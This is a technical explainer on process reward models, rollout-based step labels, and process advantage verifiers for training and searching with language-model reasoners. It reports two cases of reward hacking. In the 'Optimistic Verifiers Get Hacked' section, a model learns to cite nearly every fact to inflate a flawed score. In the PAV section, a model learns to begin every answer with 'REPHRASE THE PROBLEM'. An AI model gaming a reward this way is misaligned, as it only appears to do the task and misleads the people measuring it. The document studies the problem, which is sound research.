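Q_b(a) = the average of V_{b−1} over everything that reading region a might show

V_b = the highest Q_b(a) among the available regions

With one read left, an agent that reads the routing field learns which table applies but not what is in it, so it has to guess and is right half the time. If it opens a table instead, it finds the answer when that table applies and guesses otherwise, so its probability of being right is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With two reads left, it can read the routing field, open the right table and always be correct.

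| First read | One read left | Two reads left |
|---|---|---|
| Routing field | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Either price table | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best first read therefore depends on the budget, and the wrong choice has a regret of 0.25 in both cases. A rater who saw the form and the agent's choice, but not how many reads remained, could not tell a good choice from a bad one.

Liu and colleagues gave five open-weight vision-language models 40 pairs of decisions that differed only in the budget. No model chose correctly at both budgets in any pair. Two of them read the routing field every time, which would look like good planning in a test that only included decisions with two reads left. In a separate version of the test, GPT-5 mini chose correctly in all 48 pairs when it saw the form and a map of its regions. The comparison is uneven because the five models had to answer without reasoning first.

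In longer tasks, with three reads, an agent's total shortfall in accuracy is the sum of the regrets at each read plus any loss from a poor final answer, as the performance difference lemma implies. The three models tested lost less than 1 percentage point on average at the first read, but 22 to 27 points at the second and third combined. In one run, the first read showed which field to check next, but the model opened a different one and lost 25 points of expected accuracy. By the end, its evidence favoured neither answer, and it guessed wrong. The guess added nothing to the calculated shortfall, since the other answer was no more likely to be right.

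All these values assume an optimal continuation, which is a generous assumption for models that do so badly after the first read. With two reads left, suppose an agent that has read the routing field opens the right table with probability q and otherwise has to guess. Reading the field first is then worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5q

Opening a table first is worth 0.75 whatever the agent reads next, so reading the routing field first is better only if the agent follows it more than half the time. Similarly, restructuring the code was the better start only for an agent that was careful enough afterwards. A first read with no regret may therefore still be a poor choice for the agent that made it.

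The method also requires knowing in advance how likely each region is to show each result, and working through every possible sequence of reads. With five regions and two reads, there are at most 91 points to evaluate. For an agent on the open web, nobody can list all the pages it might find, so the values have to be estimates. Liu and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within ε of the true value, an agent that picks the read with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε by that choice.

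## Math-Shepherd: labelling a step by having a model finish the work

Human step labels are expensive because the raters must be able to follow competition mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the raters with a language model that finishes the solution from each step. The paper defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", so a step's label depends on what comes after it.

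### Hard and soft labels

The method needs only problems with known answers. To label one step:

1. Cut the solution off just after the step.
2. Give the problem and the partial solution to a model called the *completer*, which finishes the work N times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each attempt is a *rollout*.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one and count the correct answers, k.
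4. Record either a *soft label*, k/N, or a *hard label*, which is 1 if at least one answer was correct and 0 if none was.

The soft label estimates the completer's Qπ, which here is how often it would reach the correct answer from the step. The hard label is closer to whether the completer could reach that answer at all. Actualists and possibilists disagree in much the same way about whether to judge the professor's choice by what he would do later or by what he could do.

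Wang, Li and colleagues used LLemma-7B, a small mathematical model, to complete the solution eight times from each step. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 270,000 to the harder MATH problems. A process reward model trained on the hard labels then chose among 256 solutions per problem from a much larger model, DeepSeek-67B. It picked a correct one for 47.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for taking the most common answer. Using the step scores as training rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewarding whole solutions raised it to 31.3%.

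### What eight completions can show

Suppose three of eight completions reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375, with a standard error of

√(0.375 × 0.625 / 8) ≈ 0.17

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.69. Halving the error would take 32 completions.

In the bug example, restructuring was worth 0.355 under the agent's own continuation and patching was worth 0.60. With eight rollouts of each, the soft labels would differ by 0.245 on average, but the standard error of that difference is 0.24, so the worse option would sometimes get the higher label. Hard labels would rarely distinguish the two, because both would get a 1 about 97% of the time.

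Eight failures are not conclusive either, because a step from which the completer succeeds 10% of the time still gets a hard label of 0 in 43% of cases (0.9⁸). *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows with a similar calculation that hard labels of 1 are least reliable for steps with only one or two successes.

### OmegaPRM: finding the first error by halving

Finishing a 16-step solution eight times from every step takes 128 rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that needs fewer rollouts because it uses binary search to find only the first error. Lightman and colleagues had found that identifying the first error was enough for training.

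Suppose an eight-step solution has a wrong final answer. The completer first continues from step 4. At least one rollout succeeds, so the algorithm treats the first four steps as sound and searches the second half. It then tries step 6, where some rollouts succeed, and step 7, where none do, so it marks step 7 as the first error. With eight rollouts at each point, the search takes 24 rollouts, compared with 64 for checking every step. For a solution of M steps and k rollouts per check, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM.

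OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts and searches some of them for errors too. It prioritises failed rollouts that start from a point where the completer usually succeeds, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 by checking every step.

The search assumes that the completer always succeeds at least once before the first error and never after it. If the error is in step 3 and one rollout from step 4 happens to repair it, the search moves to the second half and marks a later step as the first error, without rechecking the earlier ones. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping every problem that the model solved in all 32 attempts or in none.

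### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Rollout labels can be wrong about a step's correctness in two ways. A correct step gets a 0 (a false negative) if the completer is too weak to reach the answer from it. A wrong step gets a 1 (a false positive) if the completer repairs it or reaches the answer anyway.

The problem about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 can produce both kinds of false positive. The solver wrote 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ · 5⁵, and a completer that rechecked the factorisation could still get the correct answer, 40,000. If the solver had written 2⁶ · 5⁶, the completer could get 40,000 without fixing the error, because 20! contains only four factors of 5 and the extra 5 wouldn't change the greatest common factor.

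Let g be the completer's chance of success from a sound step and h its chance from a wrong one. With hard labels from N rollouts,

chance of a false negative = (1 − g)^N

chance of a false positive = 1 − (1 − h)^N

A wrong step can succeed through repair, with probability r, or through luck if it goes unrepaired, with probability l:

h = r + (1 − r) · l

A stronger completer makes better use of sound steps, so g rises and false negatives become rarer. It also detects more mistakes, so r and h rise and false positives become more common. When N is 8, raising h from 0 to 1% adds 7.7 percentage points to the false positive rate. The figures for g and h below are invented to show the pattern.

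| Completer | g | h | Sound step marked wrong | Wrong step marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.01 | 43% | 8% |
| Middling | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2% | 34% |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0% | 98% |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

Hard labels are most informative when the completer is neither very weak nor very strong. Soft labels remain informative with stronger completers, since the strong completer still averages 0.90 from sound steps and 0.40 from wrong ones. But a perfect completer would make soft labels uninformative too. Nothing in an unfinished written solution is irreversible, so a perfect completer could ignore any mistake and start again, and every step would be labelled 1.

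More rollouts do not remove these errors. For the middling completer, going from 4 rollouts to 32 cuts false negatives from 13% to almost none but raises false positives from 19% to 81%. Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared labels with their own annotations of 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four rollouts and less accurate with more, a decline they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human annotations as the number of rollouts grew.

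### Rollout labels compared with human and model labels

Alibaba's Qwen team tried to build a process reward model on rollout labels and was disappointed with the results. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each of three sources to compare them: rollouts, a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step directly, and the people who labelled PRM800K.

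In one test, ProcessBench, the model looks for the first error in a solution. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. In the other test, the model picks one of eight solutions, and the score is the share of its picks with the right answer, averaged over seven sets of problems.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
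|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the tests, as one would expect if rollout labels measure the chance of a right answer and the other labels measure correctness. Zhang and colleagues regard the second test as misleading because it rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. That may not matter to someone who only needs the right answer. The reversal is weak evidence, since the three models are within one point of each other and none beat taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%.

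The differences on ProcessBench are much larger and depend on difficulty. On GSM8K, the model trained on rollout labels did best, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8 against 44.3 and accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels. A completer that rarely solves hard problems would produce false alarms like these. However, the human labels came from different solutions, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between rollouts and the model judge, which labelled the same solutions.

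Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions, about 40%, for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. A model trained on these detected errors much better than one trained on rollout labels alone, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. The rollouts therefore reduced the amount of training data needed, but the accuracy may have come mostly from the judge.

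Researchers disagree about whether to use soft or hard labels. Luo and colleagues found soft labels better at classifying steps (70.1% against 63.3%), Wang, Li and colleagues found little difference, and Zhang and colleagues found hard labels clearly better once they had filtered the data. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one success out of eight before calling a step correct, and results got worse each time they raised the threshold. In their data, sound steps that rarely led to success may have been a bigger problem than wrong steps that sometimes led to it.

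How to score a whole solution also depends on what the labels mean. Multiplying the step scores is reasonable when each one is the probability that the step is correct. But when each is the chance of eventual success, a difficulty near the end lowers the score of every step before it, so the product counts that difficulty many times. Zhang and colleagues found that for models trained on rollouts, the last step's score alone worked better than the product or the minimum.

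### SCAN: where completers misplace the error

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how the errors vary with a completer's ability. Four completers each labelled the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, with eight rollouts per step, and the researchers compared the first step from which no rollout succeeded with the first error marked by people. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from scratch, and the researchers called its success rate its *self-confidence*.

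Completers placed the error too early mostly on problems they could rarely solve, as expected from the formula for false negatives. The stronger Qwen completer tended to place the error too late, mostly on problems it could usually solve. The Llama completer's late placements were spread more evenly over easy and hard problems. When completers were confident, they usually placed the error slightly after the right step.

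Ding and colleagues correct for the completer's ability by dividing the soft label by the self-confidence, which is the completer's success rate from the start of the problem, and capping the result at 1. If a completer solves a problem 40% of the time from scratch and 30% of the time from a given step, the corrected label is 0.75. A weaker completer with rates of 20% and 15% gives the same label. Like an advantage, the ratio compares the step with a baseline. But a wrong step that the first completer repairs 30% of the time also gets a label of 0.75, because the correction uses only the success rates and not the reasons for them.

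They use the corrected soft labels only for the last two steps before the apparent first error, where late blame is most likely, and hard labels for earlier steps. They also leave out problems on which the completer has low self-confidence. A model trained on 197,000 of these samples reached a ProcessBench F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels. But its advantage came from the easier problems, and on OlympiadBench it scored 45.9 against 50.7 for the model trained on human labels.

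### Discarding successes that undo the step

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a correction for rollouts that repair the step being labelled. A language model reads each successful rollout and decides whether its success required fixing that step. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step.

In one example, a solver has to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101 and treats 481 as prime. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. Suppose two of eight rollouts correct this mistake and reach 40. The original soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. But both successful rollouts undid the step, so both corrected labels are 0. A process reward model trained on uncorrected labels scored the false step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained on corrected labels scored it 42.6.

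Xie and colleagues compared labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both completer and judge, correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%, and it also improved accuracy for the other six completers. Before correction, labels from the largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, were slightly less accurate than those from one with 1.5 billion (63.1% against 65.5%). The smaller model specialised in mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a larger completer does not always produce better labels.

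The correction can only turn successes into failures, so it cannot fix the label of a sound step that the completer failed to use. To fix those labels, Xie and colleagues train the reward model repeatedly and replace a label with the model's own score when the two differ by more than a set amount. ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the correction, and to 57.4 with both the correction and the repeated training.

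Xie and colleagues call the original labels noisy because a step's correctness should not depend on which model finishes the work. This criticism is right if the labels are meant to show correctness. But the uncorrected soft label was an unbiased estimate of the completer's chance of success. The corrected label estimates the chance of succeeding *without undoing this step*, which assumes a continuation in which the completer never repairs it. Uesato and colleagues' 2022 rule for human raters made a similar assumption.

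The original and corrected labels can rank steps differently. Suppose the alternative to calling 481 prime is a sound but awkward step from which the completer succeeds 20% of the time. The false step scores higher under the original labels, 0.25 to 0.20, and the sound step scores higher under the corrected ones, 0.20 to 0. A teacher marking the work should prefer the corrected labels, but someone who only cares whether this completer gets the answer should prefer the originals.

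The judge's instructions go beyond detecting repairs: it must decide whether the step "is actually correct", using the rollout as evidence. A judge could therefore reject the harmless 2⁶ · 5⁶ mistake even though no rollout needed to fix it. Some of the improvement may come from the judge's own knowledge of mathematics. The test of label quality does not show how much, because it did not include a judge working without rollouts.

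### Are generous labels worse than strict ones?

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that if a developer has to accept one kind of error, a verifier that is too strict is better than one that is too lenient. The researchers trained models to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. The policies were simple enough for a program to calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision, so the researchers could train on a flawed score while tracking the true one.

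One flawed score rewarded explanations for citing enough facts to settle the decision but did not penalise irrelevant facts, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. In the first run, the flawed score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each flawed score ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and weighted this by the share of training steps in which the score gave the model anything to learn from. For the same amount of this error, scores that were too high on average did 2.3 times as much damage as scores that were too low. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but its 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, and the damage was much smaller. Scores that were too low could also do serious damage, since random errors of this kind left the true score at 0.65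 to 0.68 in two runs, about as bad as with the generous score.

Their explanation is that a model can learn to produce whatever a generous score overrates, whereas a strict score mostly wastes good attempts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar view in *Checking the Checkers*, drawing on 58 studies of faulty scoring. They find that the most important factor is whether the model can learn to trigger the error. They cite a study of code generation in which models scored 20.8 without scoring errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. However, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found random false negatives more harmful on GSM8K.

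None of these experiments used rollout labels, so how far the result applies to such labels depends on whether a solver can exploit their false positives. A solver could do so if the completer reliably repaired some kind of mistake, such as a skipped check, because the solver would then not be penalized for it. This would do little harm to a solver that makes the same repair itself, but would mislead one that cannot. Developers can reduce the mismatch between the two models by choosing a completer that suits the solver.

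With a very strong completer, nearly every step may get a 1, so the labels hardly distinguish between steps. Arunkumar and colleagues saw the same problem with a score that checked only the decision, not the reasons. Every attempt soon got full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps.

Labels that are too strict cause a similar problem. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that rejected every answer in English. Training slowed but did not collapse, because one model learned to answer in Chinese. But if a checker rejects every answer in a subject, a model can learn nothing from that subject. A weak completer has the same effect on the hardest problems, where both sound and unsound steps get a 0.

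## Process advantage verifiers: choosing whose continuation to measure

Labels made by having a model finish the work depend on which model finishes it. Research on Math-Shepherd mostly treated this as a source of error, but in *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat it as a choice. They conclude that the most useful step scores for improving a particular agent usually come from another policy's continuations rather than the agent's own. They measure how much a step changes the success rate of this second policy, called the *prover*. A model trained to predict this change is a *process advantage verifier* (PAV).

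*Rewarding Progress* counts a step as good if rewarding it leads to more right answers. The step need not be mathematically interesting or even correct, since a model may need trivial or repetitive steps to find the answer. Earlier automatic step scores did poorly by this standard, improving on outcome reward models by only 1% to 2% when used as training rewards.

### A better step from a worse position

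Beam search builds several solutions at once. The model proposes a few next steps from each partial solution, a scorer ranks all the proposals together, and the search continues from only the best few. Many systems rank by action value, the agent's chance of success after the step.

In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a search with room for two partial solutions keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20. The figures below are invented to fit those two changes.

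| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the first partial solution | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| B, from the first partial solution | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| C, from the second partial solution | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

Ranking by action value keeps A and B, so the search abandons the second partial solution just after its best step. B outranks C only because it started from a better position, since action value depends on both the step and the position before it.

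The problem arises only when steps from different situations compete for limited room in a search. Action value and progress always rank two steps from the same situation in the same order, because progress subtracts the same starting value from both. A search with unlimited room would not have to drop any steps.

The agent is now more likely to succeed from B than from C, regardless of how it got there. Keeping B would therefore be the right choice if the agent were going to finish both solutions unaided. But a beam search keeps selecting among the agent's steps, so the agent's usual success rate doesn't measure its chances under the search, and a second approach may be worth more than its current value suggests. This is a reason to give progress some weight alongside action value.

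### The combined reward

Setlur and colleagues therefore add the two together:

score(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) + α · Aμ(s, a)

Here π is the agent, μ is the prover and α sets the weight on progress. In a written solution, Aμ is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. The two terms can measure different continuations, since the agent finishes the work in Q and the prover finishes it in A.

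Even when the agent is its own prover, the formula can change how the search ranks its options. With α = 0.5, B scores 0.55 − 0.025 = 0.525 and C scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. C scores higher than B whenever α is above 0.2.

In training, however, the agent's own advantage adds nothing. A policy gradient method lets the agent act, then adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to its score. Adding the same number V(s) to the score of every action in a state has no effect on the average update:

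Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) · V(s) = V(s) · ∇Σₐ π(a | s) = V(s) · ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting V(s) from Qπ to get Aπ therefore doesn't change the average update. Using Qπ + αAπ multiplies that update by 1 + α, which a trainer could also do by taking larger steps.

This result is about averages, but a real trainer works from a limited number of runs. Estimating the agent's own advantage at each step, as VinePPO does, can make the updates less noisy. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) found that, on an easy puzzle, VinePPO needed fewer rounds of training than a method that gave every step in a solution the same credit. The extra rollouts made each round about five times slower.

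### Provers that are too strong or too weak

If the agent's own advantage is redundant, a very capable prover may seem the obvious alternative. But a prover that succeeds after almost every step cannot separate good steps from bad ones, and neither can one that almost always fails, just as with Math-Shepherd's completers. These invented success rates show the pattern:

| Prover | Before the step | After a useful step | After a harmful step |
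|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Middling | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Very strong | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Only the middling prover's advantages, +0.20 and −0.20, are large enough to guide training. With the other two provers, the agent learns almost entirely from the final result.

Setlur and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. A small network had to write ten symbols containing a hidden sequence of five, and was rewarded only if all five appeared in order. The prover was a simple program whose strength could be adjusted, on a scale where the network started at about 5. With a prover of strength 10, the network reached 100% success in 350 rounds, while training on the final result alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped, because weaker ones could not finish a partly correct sequence and stronger ones could finish from almost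 anywhere.

For language models, a convenient way to adjust the strength is to let the agent try K times and count the step as successful if any attempt is right. If the agent's success rate after a step is Q, the rate for this *best-of-K* prover is

1 − (1 − Q)^K

No second model is needed, since the prover's success rate follows from the agent's. The most informative K depends on how hard the problem is:

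| Attempts (K) | Hard problem: good step, poor step | Gap | Easier problem: good step, poor step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34, 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.94, 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.97, 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00 |

A prover with K = 32 attempts separates the steps best on the hard problem but doesn't separate them at all on the easier one, so using a single K for a whole set of problems is a compromise.

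### The theorem on complementary provers

A prover must also agree with the agent to some extent about which steps are better. Setlur and colleagues combine both requirements in a theorem about one small update of the agent. With α = 1 and exact values, they put the improvement, averaged over states, at no less than roughly

η · [ Var(Aμ) + E(Aμ · Aπ) ]

where η is the size of the update, and the variance and the average run over the steps the agent would take. The variance is large when the prover distinguishes the agent's steps. The second term is positive when prover and agent tend to favour the same steps and negative when they tend to disagree. The paper calls provers that distinguish steps well without disagreeing too much *complementary*.

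The two requirements are sensible, but the proof contains sign errors and the formula can predict an improvement where there is none. A direct calculation shows this. A small update changes each action's probability in proportion to how far its score is above or below average. The agent's expected result therefore changes by η times the covariance between the scores and the agent's own advantages:

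η · [ Var(Aπ) + α · E(Aμ · Aπ) ]

In the bug example, the agent restructures or patches with equal probability, and its own advantages are −0.1225 for restructuring and +0.1225 for patching. A perfect prover, which would restructure and follow up carefully, has advantages of 0 for restructuring and −0.35 for patching. With α = 1, restructuring scores 0.355 + 0 = 0.355 and patching scores 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, so the update makes the agent restructure more often, which lowers its chance of success.

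At this decision, the published formula gives an improvement of 0.0306 − 0.0214 = +0.0092, but the direct calculation gives a decline, 0.0150 − 0.0214 = −0.0064. The prover's values for the two steps are clearly different, but they put the steps in the wrong order for this agent.

Both requirements still apply after the correction, but they are no longer separate. A prover whose success rate is nearly the same whichever step the agent takes has advantages near zero and contributes nothing. A prover whose success rate does vary between steps helps only if its advantages broadly agree with the agent's. Best-of-K provers meet this condition because their success rate rises whenever the agent's does, so they always rank steps from the same situation in the same order as the agent's success rate would. When success is rare, their advantages are about K times the agent's own, which in effect gives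 hard problems more weight in training.

### How a weaker prover can help

A prover doesn't have to be better than the agent, because the agent isn't copying it. Suppose a strong agent succeeds 82% of the time after a clear step and 80% after a muddled one, while a weaker model succeeds 50% and 10% of the time. Both models do better after the clear step, but the gap is 2 percentage points for the agent and 40 for the weaker model. A trainer would need about 3,100 rollouts per step from the agent for the gap to be twice its standard error, but only nine from the weaker model.

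Setlur and colleagues make a related argument with exact values. Even if a prover succeeds less often than the agent overall, its success rate can vary more across the agent's steps than the agent's does. Learning from such a prover differs from imitation, where a weak teacher usually limits the student.

### Adding up the rewards

The case against action values is stronger when a trainer adds up rewards over a whole run. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that advantages under any prover policy can serve as step rewards without changing which behaviour is best, whereas action values can make a worse policy look best. The first result follows from the performance difference lemma, which states that the agent's total advantage under the prover equals the agent's expected result minus the prover's. Since the prover's expected result is fixed, maximising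 the total also maximises the agent's expected result.

In the bug example, a careless prover always patches and succeeds 60% of the time. It would succeed only 10% of the time after restructuring.

| Plan | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructure, then follow up carefully | 0.10 + 0.95 = 1.05 | −0.50 + 0.85 = 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Patch, then anything | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.60 |

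The action values favour the worse plan because they count the prover's low chance of success after restructuring, even though the agent then follows up carefully. With advantages, the second step's gain makes up for the first step's loss.

PAV training credits each step with the final result and that step's own progress under the prover, but not with the progress of later steps. Restructuring would therefore receive −0.50 from this prover even if a careful follow-up came next. Including later progress would remove this error, but also the prover's influence. From any step onwards, the prover's gains and losses add up to the final result minus its chance of success before that step, and that chance cancels out of the average update. A prover can therefore speed up learning on average only by biasing the update toward steps that raise its own chance of success, which is why its advantages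 have to agree with the agent's.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a more general rule for agents built on language models. Step rewards preserve the best behaviour only if every action with the highest total step reward also has the best expected outcome. That total depends on the assumed continuation, so looking at step scores one at a time is not enough to tell whether they meet this condition.

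When Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's advantage with its action value in training, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often went on to give a wrong answer. A strong prover can still succeed after this step, so the step has a high action value, but its advantage is close to zero because it makes no progress. With exact values for every possible step, the two rewards would have produced the same update. The failure occurs because training uses a limited sample of steps, so the model can settle on a useless but rewarded step before it finds a better one.

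### Search with 2B, 9B and 27B models

For the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues used three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and first trained each on solutions to MATH problems. To make training data for the verifiers, they ran 20 rollouts from each step and collected more than 300,000 partial solutions with estimated success rates. When the total number of rollouts was small, covering more solutions worked better than measuring each step more precisely, and the reverse held when it was larger.

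The search experiments sampled three candidate next steps from each partial solution and ranked them by the combined score. The prover was a best-of-4 policy. The comparison method generated complete solutions and used an outcome reward model to select one.

Search with PAVs was 8% to 10% more accurate than that method. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in computation as 1.5 to 5 times, but its results section gives it as 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest. Part of the gain could come from searching step by step rather than from PAVs, so a fairer comparison is with beam search that ranks steps by the agent's action value alone. For the 9B model, PAVs matched that search with about an eighth of the computation.

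The choice of prover affected results roughly as the theory suggests. For the 2B agent, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 9B model was the best prover for the 2B agent, and the 27B model for the 9B agent. For the 27B agent, the weaker 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

Setlur and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration, and PAV search did produce at least one right answer more often. But they also found that the combined score predicted the 9B agent's success better than the agent's estimated action value did, especially early in a solution. This would be impossible if the estimates were exact, because the action value is by definition the agent's chance of success. Some of the benefit may therefore also come from compensating for errors in the estimates.

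### Training with progress rewards

For reinforcement learning, the researchers first trained each of the 2B and 9B models on its own correct solutions, then compared training on the combined reward with training on outcome rewards alone. They set the weight on progress to 5 for the 2B model and 3 for the 9B model, compared with 0.5 for both in search.

PAV rewards raised accuracy by 11% for the 2B model and 15% for the 9B model, more than 7% above outcome rewards. (The margin given in the abstract is more than 6%.) PAV training also reached the same accuracy as outcome training in about a sixth of the rounds.

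Training with PAVs also made the models' solutions more varied. Given up to 128 attempts at a problem, the 2B model trained with PAVs was more likely to find a right answer than the one trained on outcomes. With 64 attempts or more, the outcome-trained model did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues explain that outcome rewards penalise every step of a failed solution equally, while PAVs can still reward the steps that made progress.

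The researchers tried the original 2B and 9B models as provers, and the 2B model was better for both agents. For the 2B agent, this prover was an earlier version of itself. This is consistent with the redundancy result, which applies only when the prover is identical to the agent being updated. The provers stayed fixed during training and the agents soon surpassed them, yet accuracy kept rising. The paper leaves open how to choose or update a prover as the agent improves.

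### Later comparisons in mathematics

Later studies mostly used the idea of progress to label steps as good or bad. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison of three rules for calling a step good. Its judges reason about a step before giving a verdict, and were trained on labels from 16 rollouts per step. The table gives ProcessBench scores and the share of problems that a 7B model solved when its judge could reject a step and ask for another.

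| A step is good if | ProcessBench, 1.5B judge | ProcessBench, 7B judge | Problems solved, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one rollout succeeds | 36.1 | 53.8 | 61.9% |
| The combined PAV score is above zero | 34.8 | 61.9 | 63.2% |
| The success rate stays above a set share of its previous level | 36.2 | 60.5 | 63.3% |

Without a judge, the 7B model solved 57.4% of the problems. Both progress rules made the larger judge considerably better at finding errors, but made little difference to the smaller judge or to the number of problems solved. The judge's training method mattered more. An ordinary 7B classifier scored only 38.9 with the first rule and 39.7 with the second.

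Xiong and colleagues motivate their progress rules with two steps that the first rule labels good: one raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, and the other lowers it from 60% to 55%. But their progress rules would usually label both steps good too. The second step keeps 92% of the earlier success rate, above the 80% threshold they mention. With a best-of-4 prover, its advantage is only −0.015, far too small to cancel an action value of 0.55. The rules detect steep drops but not small ones, which may be an advantage when 16 rollouts can't measure small changes reliably.

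A similar comparison in *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gains. The verifier scored 73.2 on ProcessBench with labels based on whether any rollout succeeded, 74.1 to 74.3 with labels based on the change in success rate, and 75.2 when a good step had to keep at least 80% of the previous rate. Allowing no drop at all reduced the score to 72.3. A neutral step leaves the true rate unchanged, so random error would make the estimate fall about half the time. Zhao and colleagues had also discarded about half their data because a language model disagreed with the labels, which probably narrowed the differences between the rules.

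*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* tested a weaker prover by adding progress measured under a 1.5B math model to ordinary rollout labels from an 8B model. This raised the ProcessBench score from 27.7 to 36.6 but used 2.38 times as many generated tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra rollouts. The paper's own method mostly avoids rollouts by measuring how much a step raises a model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones. Combined with rollouts for the first step only, this method scored 36.8 with less than a fifth of the tokens that ordinary rollout labels needed.

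These studies support measuring how much a step changes the chance of success, rather than only whether success is still possible. They give weaker evidence about which prover to choose, because most did not vary the prover and ProcessBench tests whether a judge finds errors rather than whether its scores improve an agent.

### Outside mathematics

Progress rewards failed in the most careful test outside mathematics. Prakash and Buvanesh gave a 1.5B model a map with ten paths leading out from a centre, each ten points long, and asked for the path to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded, so it learned nothing from outcome rewards. Progress rewards should help in exactly this situation, but a best-of-4 prover based on the same model never succeeded either, so every advantage was zero.

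They then based the provers on two models that already solved about 65% and 85% of these puzzles. Now 50% to 60% of the steps had a non-zero advantage, yet the agent still solved nothing and often repeated characters until it ran out of space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the agent. The provers may also have been too strong, because the researchers again counted the best of four attempts. If attempts were independent, that would raise a 65% success rate to over 98%. The researchers had to write their own version of the method because no official code was available, but it worked on an easier puzzle with three short paths. The agent finally solved the hard puzzle through ordinary outcome training with some medium-sized puzzles mixed in.

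*ProgRM* (2025) defines progress differently for agents that operate computer programs. It rewards them for moving through the key steps that successful runs have in common, and assumes that progress rises evenly from one key step to the next. It doesn't estimate how likely any policy is to finish from a given point. An agent that solved the task by an unusual route could make real progress without earning this reward.

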